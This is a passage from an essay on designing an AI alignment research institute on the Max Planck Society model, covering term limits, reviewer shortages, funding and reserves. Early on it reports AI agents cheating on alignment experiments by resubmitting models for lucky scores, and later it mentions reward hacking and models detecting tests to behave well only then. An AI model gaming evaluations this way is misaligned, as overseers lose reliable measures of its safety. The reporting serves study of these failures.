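In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the two models were close in ability, so the result is only weak evidence about aligning a far more capable successor.

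If these results hold up, researchers could find a workable fix for some failures within days of having good benchmarks for them. Those failures might then need much less attention. But the agents mainly refined published methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their attempts trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach already in the literature. People still chose which failures to study and how to measure them.

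Other failures may appear only when an AI system works on a task for days, which would make each attempt to fix them much slower. Chen, Wen and Kirchner first presented the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title is more accurate because it adds the words "well-characterized".

The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same model in the hope of scoring higher by chance. The researchers excluded these cases, which they found partly by reading the agents' chains of thought. If future models become harder to monitor, as Astra did, reading their chains of thought will become a less reliable check just as people hand over more of the research to them.

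### Problems that outlast the methods

In most of these cases, the people involved changed their approach while the underlying problem remained:

| Case | Time | Change of approach | Problem that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Two changes in 2025 | From sparse autoencoders to more practical tests | Understanding what happens inside a model |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Just over a year | From reliance on written reasoning to a search for additional audits | Detecting hidden misbehaviour |
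| Superalignment | Ten months | From a dedicated team to work spread across the company | Supervising systems more capable than people |
| MIRI | Six years, 2017–2023 | From technical research to policy | Preventing loss of control over smarter-than-human AI |

MIRI changed its priorities the most. Its larger aim stayed the same, but its staff began to spend more time on how governments could stop such a system from being built than on how to align one. This work requires different expertise, whereas an interpretability researcher can switch from sparse autoencoders to linear probes and use much the same skills.

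The problem of specifying goals is at least as old as MIRI's work on alignment, which began around 2003. A developer has to turn what people want into a goal a system can pursue, and the system may satisfy the instructions without doing what anyone intended. Reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success, is a present-day version of this problem and was one of the ten failures in the August study. Researchers can now measure some examples and reduce them in small models, but this does not give them a general way to specify what people want.

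Supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors is also an unsolved problem. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe a plan in which each generation of AI helps to check that the next is safe. They are concerned about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The researchers, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, report minimal progress in training AI to do such tasks reliably, despite considerable effort.

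Deciding how much to trust a set of safety tests is one of these tasks. Suppose each of three tests has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If all three tests miss the same models, the chance is still 10%. Someone who wrongly assumed independence would underestimate this chance a hundredfold, even though each test worked as described. AI agents with the same training may make this mistake more likely, because their errors could be similar.

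In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and they could safely be wrong until better evidence arrived. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers may not be able to correct their errors in time, because a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system.

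A problem may stay on the agenda for twenty years because it is hard and important, or because the people working on it have become attached to it. Critics of MIRI suspect the second reason. In the discussion of MIRI's fundraiser, one commenter quoted a review by Clara Collier, who complained that MIRI's central argument had not changed even though modern AI works quite differently from the systems Yudkowsky imagined in 2008. A MIRI employee replied that the argument had never depended on a particular technology, and that it was still difficult to specify a powerful system's goals.

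OpenAI and the AI Security Institute have both described controlling systems smarter than people as an unsolved problem, so MIRI is not alone in this view. That is a good reason to keep working on the problem, but it does not justify any particular research programme. Bowkis and colleagues count choosing between research directions among the tasks that people judge badly, so an institute that can run experiments faster will not necessarily know which programme to end.

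## Which of these rules could an alignment institute use?

The director's freedom to change topic without asking anyone is probably the Max Planck rule that best suits alignment research. Waiting for directors to retire would renew an institute too slowly for this field, so fixed terms would have to replace retirement. Outside review could work, but the field is small, and many of its experts have worked together or depend on the same funder.

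Nobody appears to have published a proposal to apply rules like the Max Planck Society's to alignment, so these judgements are inferences from other fields. People have proposed other kinds of alignment institute. Guillaume Corlouer, for example, suggested one with small specialised teams and fellowships to train students quickly.

Germany may soon have to choose such rules for the AI security institute it plans, which would study the capabilities and risks of advanced models. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, four cities are competing to host it, but the government has yet to settle many questions about what the institute will do. Limits on research leaders' terms would be easier to introduce now than after the first leaders start.

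### Fixed terms instead of retirement

A researcher who becomes head of a department at 32 and retires at 67 holds the post for 35 years. Some leaders in alignment are at this early stage of their careers. Maksym Andriushchenko finished his doctorate in 2024 and started the safety group he runs in Tübingen the following year. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists more than 60 active organisations in technical AI safety. More than four in five of them began in 2020 or later, so hardly anyone has led one for as long as a Max Planck director typically serves.

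Suppose an alignment institute has six departments, and their leaders leave at evenly spaced times. If each leader serves for 20 years, a department becomes vacant every 3.3 years. If leaders instead have seven-year terms and a 50% chance of one renewal, they serve for 10.5 years on average:

(0.5 × 7) + (0.5 × 14) = 10.5 years

Dividing this by six gives a vacancy every 1.75 years. The table compares four arrangements. Its last column assumes that a department's method becomes obsolete at a random point in the leader's tenure and that the leader never changes course.

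| Arrangement | Average tenure | One vacancy every | Average wait for the obsolete department |
|---|---|---|---|
| From age 32 to retirement at 67 | 35 years | 5.8 years | 17.5 years |
| 20-year tenures | 20 years | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| Seven-year terms, half renewed once | 10.5 years | 1.75 years | 5.8 years |
| Seven-year terms, no renewal | 7 years | 1.2 years | 3.5 years |

Fixed terms would therefore give the institute regular chances to hire someone with a new approach. But the department that most needs to change would still wait almost six years on average.

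The Max Planck Society appoints directors for seven-year terms but renews them by default. To get the turnover in the third row, an alignment institute would have to let appointments lapse unless someone made a good case for renewal, and allow only one renewal. The two-term limit would cap tenure even if reviewers were generous. If they renewed nine leaders in ten, the average tenure would be 13.3 years, and a department would become vacant every 2.2 years.

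A new institute would also have to spread out its first appointments. If it hired all six leaders in the same year, it would have no planned vacancies for seven years, and then about three at once. It could avoid this by giving the first leaders terms of different lengths.

With more vacancies, the institute would also have to find more new leaders, about 11 over 20 years compared with six if everyone served for 20 years. That would be hard in a field with few experienced people, and a failed search can leave a department without direction, as happened at the history institute in Göttingen.

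### Three safety groups in Tübingen

The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, which grew out of the Society's institute for metals research, already has alignment researchers. It shares several group leaders with the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, a privately funded institute for machine learning. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Research Groups* lists 12 groups, three of which work mainly on safety:

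- Jonas Geiping's group, which began in October 2023, studies whether technical methods can make machine learning safe and secure.
- Andriushchenko's group, which began in September 2025, works on AI agents that act on their own and on ways to test advanced models.
- Sahar Abdelnabi's group, which began in October 2025, also works on agents, with an emphasis on security and on cooperation between several of them.

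All three lead independent research groups at the Max Planck institute, according to Tübingen AI Center's *New Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen* and ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety*. Because they lead groups rather than departments, the institute could take up the subject without waiting for a director to retire.

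The ELLIS institute combines fixed terms with research freedom. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's call for applications, *Principal Investigator Positions (m/f/d) as Hector Endowed Fellows* (October 2025), offered posts for an initial six years, with full academic freedom, no teaching and generous research funding. Leaders might also have a tenure-track option at the Max Planck institute. The three safety leaders arrived before this call, so their terms may differ.

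Some of their funding is much shorter-term. The UK government is paying five researchers in the three groups for two years to study test awareness, a model's ability to detect that someone is testing it. A model that behaves well only during tests could look safe and then cause harm in use. The grant lets the groups put more people on an urgent problem without committing a six-year post to it.

The disadvantage is that funders can influence what the groups study. The British money comes from the Alignment Project, which has its own list of priorities, six of which the Tübingen work covers. In January 2026, *PI Maksym Andriushchenko awarded funding from Coefficient Giving* (ELLIS Institute Tübingen, 2026) announced another $1 million for Andriushchenko's research from Coefficient Giving, a large American funder. The leaders are free to choose their topics, but they can hire more people for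 topics that funders like.

The ELLIS institute's funding also has a time limit. ELLIS (2022) announced €100 million from the Hector Foundation over ten years. An institute in this position can't promise anyone a post until retirement unless another employer takes over. Geiping's group is the oldest of the three, and a six-year term from October 2023 would end in 2029. So it is too early to tell whether the institute will use the end of a term to change direction or simply keep successful leaders.

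### Freedom to change topic

Suppose a department has to change its approach every two years to keep up with the field. A leader who stays for 10.5 years would face about five such changes, but the institute would replace the leader only once. Most of the changes would therefore have to come from people already in their jobs.

A Max Planck director can change research direction in an afternoon, whereas an alignment researcher with a grant to improve one interpretability method may have to finish work that no longer seems useful. Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed direction twice in 2025 without needing a new leader or a new grant competition.

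Changing direction should also be easier in alignment than in many sciences. An alignment researcher can use the same processors and programming skills for a different experiment the next day, whereas an astronomer can't turn a radio telescope into a particle detector. Theoretical work is an exception, since someone who has spent ten years on the mathematics of ideal agents may have little experience of training models.

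An institute could protect this freedom by defining each department by a problem rather than a method. A department set up to find out what happens inside AI models could drop sparse autoencoders and keep its purpose. If it were defined by sparse autoencoders instead, its members would have to argue for closing their own department in order to drop them.

However, a leader who is free to change direction may not do so. The director of the hypothetical protein department had complete freedom and kept using the old method. A leader also can't always acquire the expertise a new direction needs. An institute moving from technical research to policy, as MIRI did, would need a vacancy or extra money to hire people who have it. Leaders can also change direction too often. One who follows each new model release may abandon slow work just before it produces a result.

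### Reviewers in a small field

Outside review depends on finding people who understand a department's work but have no stake in it. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, and that the number was growing by 21% a year. At that rate, there would be about 730 in 2026.

These figures are rough estimates based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, and the final number for each organisation is partly a guess. One commenter argued from earlier revisions that the true total could be one and a half to two times as high. By contrast, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) suggested that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

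Conference papers give another measure. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers on AI safety and ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found 1,233 authors who had at least two papers and worked only on safety. Some of these authors will have moved to other subjects, and the count omits people who publish only online.

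The Max Planck Society's conflict-of-interest rules would affect many of these people. The Society bars close collaborators and recent supervisors, and decides case by case on financial interests, joint editorships, and work in the same committees or scientific networks, looking back six years. That period covers the whole history of most alignment organisations, whereas in an older field it would cover a small part of most careers.

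Even a young researcher can have connections to many potential reviewers. Andriushchenko has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute, the Center for AI Safety and the company Gray Swan AI. In the 2025 estimate, these five organisations account for 113 of roughly 600 full-time researchers, or almost a fifth. Only the people he worked with would need checking, but he also led a chapter of a report by more than 100 experts, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs contribute to the International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Under a strict reading of the Society's rules, each of those experts might need a case-by-case decision before reviewing him.

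The shortage is more serious in some specialisms than in others. The 2025 estimate lists ten organisations that mainly study interpretability, with 122 full-time researchers between them. If one in five is senior enough to assess a department, a third of those have disqualifying ties, and half of the rest are too busy, about eight remain. Under the Max Planck system, a board that wanted two interpretability specialists would need four nominations. Eight candidates would be enough for that, but the board would soon run out of new names.

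Agent foundations, once MIRI's main priority, has only eight full-time researchers at three active organisations on the same list. One or two might be senior enough to serve on a board, and conflicts of interest could rule them out. These counts miss specialists at organisations listed under another heading, but even twice as many would not be enough for a board.

### Companies and funders

Excluding everyone who works for an AI company would make the shortage worse. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta employ about 15% of the researchers in the 2025 estimate, and several commenters thought the estimate undercounted company staff. These researchers often know the most capable models best. But their employers could profit from a favourable verdict on a cheap safety method, and some of the researchers may own shares in the company they work for.

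An institute should at least require reviewers to declare such interests. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises an article on AI policy for not disclosing that five of its 17 authors had company affiliations. Max Planck boards can invite an extra expert to a single meeting. An alignment institute could invite company researchers in the same way, to explain technical points and answer questions without voting on the department's future.

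Shared funding is harder to avoid. *AI safety funder bulletin* calls Coefficient Giving, which supports Andriushchenko's group, "the biggest funder in the space by far". It also reports that an alternative funder, Longview Philanthropy, directed more than $60 million in 2025. But a reviewer who depends on Coefficient Giving may hesitate to criticise a programme that Coefficient Giving has chosen to support.

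The Max Planck list of conflicts does not include sharing a funder. That makes sense where governments pay for most research, but in alignment a single private funder has much more influence. Barring everyone it supports could remove many of the reviewers who don't work for companies. A more practical rule would be to disclose the connection and reserve two seats for people who have never received the funder's money. 80,000 Hours' career guide *Grantmaking for AI safety* begins with such a disclosure, because Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours.

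### Reviewers from other disciplines

Some questions about alignment research don't require an alignment specialist. A statistician can examine whether three safety tests are likely to miss the same dangerous models, and a computer security researcher can judge whether a test allows for an opponent who adapts.

Alignment researchers may not know many such people. Roytburg and Miller found that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety specialists. However, among authors with at least two papers, 2,328 had written on both safety and ethics, almost twice as many as had written only on safety. They know some of the literature without belonging entirely to the safety community.

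Outsiders have biases too. Roytburg and Miller describe an objection, common among AI ethics researchers, that work on human extinction takes money and attention away from harms that are already happening. A reviewer who holds this view might want to close a department that works on extinction, however good its research was. The institute could ask outsiders to judge a department's methods and evidence, and leave the choice of problems to the full board.

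*An alignment journal features and policies*, which sets out plans for a new alignment journal, proposes to recruit reviewers from neighbouring disciplines, let anyone nominate a reviewer, and normally invite no more than one person suggested by a paper's authors. An institute that chose its reviewers this way would give the people under review less influence than they have at a Max Planck institute.

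The journal also plans to pay reviewers, most likely about $500 to $2,000 per paper. One suggested rate is $100 plus $20 a page. At that rate, an institute would pay each reviewer $4,100 to read a 200-page status report, or $36,900 for a board of nine. A large institute could easily afford this, though some government employees would not be allowed to accept the money.

### Yearly advice and rarer funding decisions

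A Max Planck-style board that visits every three years could miss a whole change of method in alignment research. Yearly visits would fix this, but if each could lead to a budget cut, leaders would favour projects that produce results within 12 months. An alignment institute should therefore separate advice from decisions about money more sharply than the Society does.

Each year, three outside scientists could spend two days at the institute and give every leader written advice, but they would have no say over budgets. A different panel of five could spend two days on a department in the sixth year of its leader's first term and recommend whether to renew it. With six departments, the institute would need one of these larger reviews every 1.75 years.

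This would take about 12 reviewer-days a year, not counting preparation, compared with nine for a nine-member board that meets for three days every three years. The extra demand is modest, but it falls on a small group, and the yearly advisers would have to change as the departments' topics changed.

The yearly visit would be most useful if each leader had to name in advance a result that would make the department drop its current method. Otherwise, a leader can explain away each disappointing experiment separately. A department developing an interpretability tool might name failure to beat a simple linear probe on several practical tasks. The advisers could then check whether that result had occurred and, if so, whether the leader had a good reason to continue.

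The Max Planck Society keeps all of this advice secret, but an alignment institute could publish some of it. It could publish a page on each department's main strengths and weaknesses and keep the full report private. The planned journal would do something similar, keeping its discussions confidential but publishing a reviewer's short assessment with each accepted paper.

### A reserve and money for closing departments

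Even if vacancies are frequent, there won't always be one when a new problem appears. An institute could keep part of its budget in reserve to hire a few people immediately, as the Max Planck Society does on a larger scale with its President's innovation fund.

An institute also needs to set aside money for winding down departments. If closing a department leaves doctoral candidates without supervision or pay, reviewers will be reluctant to recommend closure. If the institute decided whether to close a department a year before its leader's term ended, and guaranteed half the department's budget for two years afterwards, staff would have three years from the decision, the length of a typical doctoral contract in the Max Planck Society.

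Take an institute with €24 million a year and departments that cost €4 million each. Six departments would use all the money. With five, it would have €4 million a year left:

| Purpose | Average cost per year |
|---|---|
| Five departments | €20.0 million |
| Wind-downs, each costing €4 million, once every 2.1 years | €1.9 million |
| Reserve for new topics | €2.1 million |

The institute would thus give up one department in six to make the others easier to close and new topics easier to start. The loss could be smaller in practice, because leaders know years ahead when their second term will end and can stop hiring in time.

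The reserve could pay for three small groups at €700,000 a year each. If every group had a strict limit of two years, the institute could start a new one every eight months on average. Without the limit, the first three groups might keep the money and leave nothing for the next problem. A successful group could continue if a department took it over or an outside funder supported it. People without a department should be able to apply, or the department leaders may treat the reserve as an addition to their own budgets.

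New topics can also enter the field through new organisations. According to the charitable funding platform Manifund, a call named Project Tailwind invited founders in September 2026 to start organisations that work on catastrophic risks from AI. If founders can find money quickly, a single institute has less need to cover every new topic. But a new organisation must first find staff and computing power, which an institute with a reserve already has.

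### Long projects and company jobs

Fixed terms may discourage long projects, which matters because some alignment problems have been open for more than 20 years. AI agents can already make quick progress on failures that are easy to measure, so the most valuable work in the field could be slow.

An institute could respond by giving one of its six departments a 14-year term from the start, perhaps for theoretical research. A department would then become vacant every 1.8 years on average instead of every 1.75, so the institute would lose little flexibility. It could also let an unfinished project keep its wind-down money if it moves to a university. Neither measure would help a project that needed 20 years and a large team, but few alignment projects seem to depend on one institution for that long.

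The other objection is that researchers will leave for AI companies if an institute does not offer them permanent posts. This is plausible, and it would do more harm in alignment than in most fields. The institute would lose a researcher with each departure, and an independent reviewer could become one with a conflict of interest.

But job security is only one reason to choose an employer. Companies can also offer high salaries, more computing power and access to unreleased models, which a permanent post at an institute would not provide. Company jobs are not especially secure, however. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team after ten months, so seven years of guaranteed funding could look attractive by comparison. The ELLIS institute advertises globally competitive packages and easy links with start-ups alongside its six-year posts, which suggests that it does not expect academic freedom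 alone to attract researchers. Abdelnabi came to Tübingen from Microsoft, but one move is little evidence of how many researchers go the other way.

Fixed terms would probably be hardest on experienced research engineers, who may not want to lead a department and could earn much more at a company. The institute could employ them permanently in a central team and assign them to departments as needed. Their skills would remain useful when a department closed, and they would not depend on its leader for their next contract.
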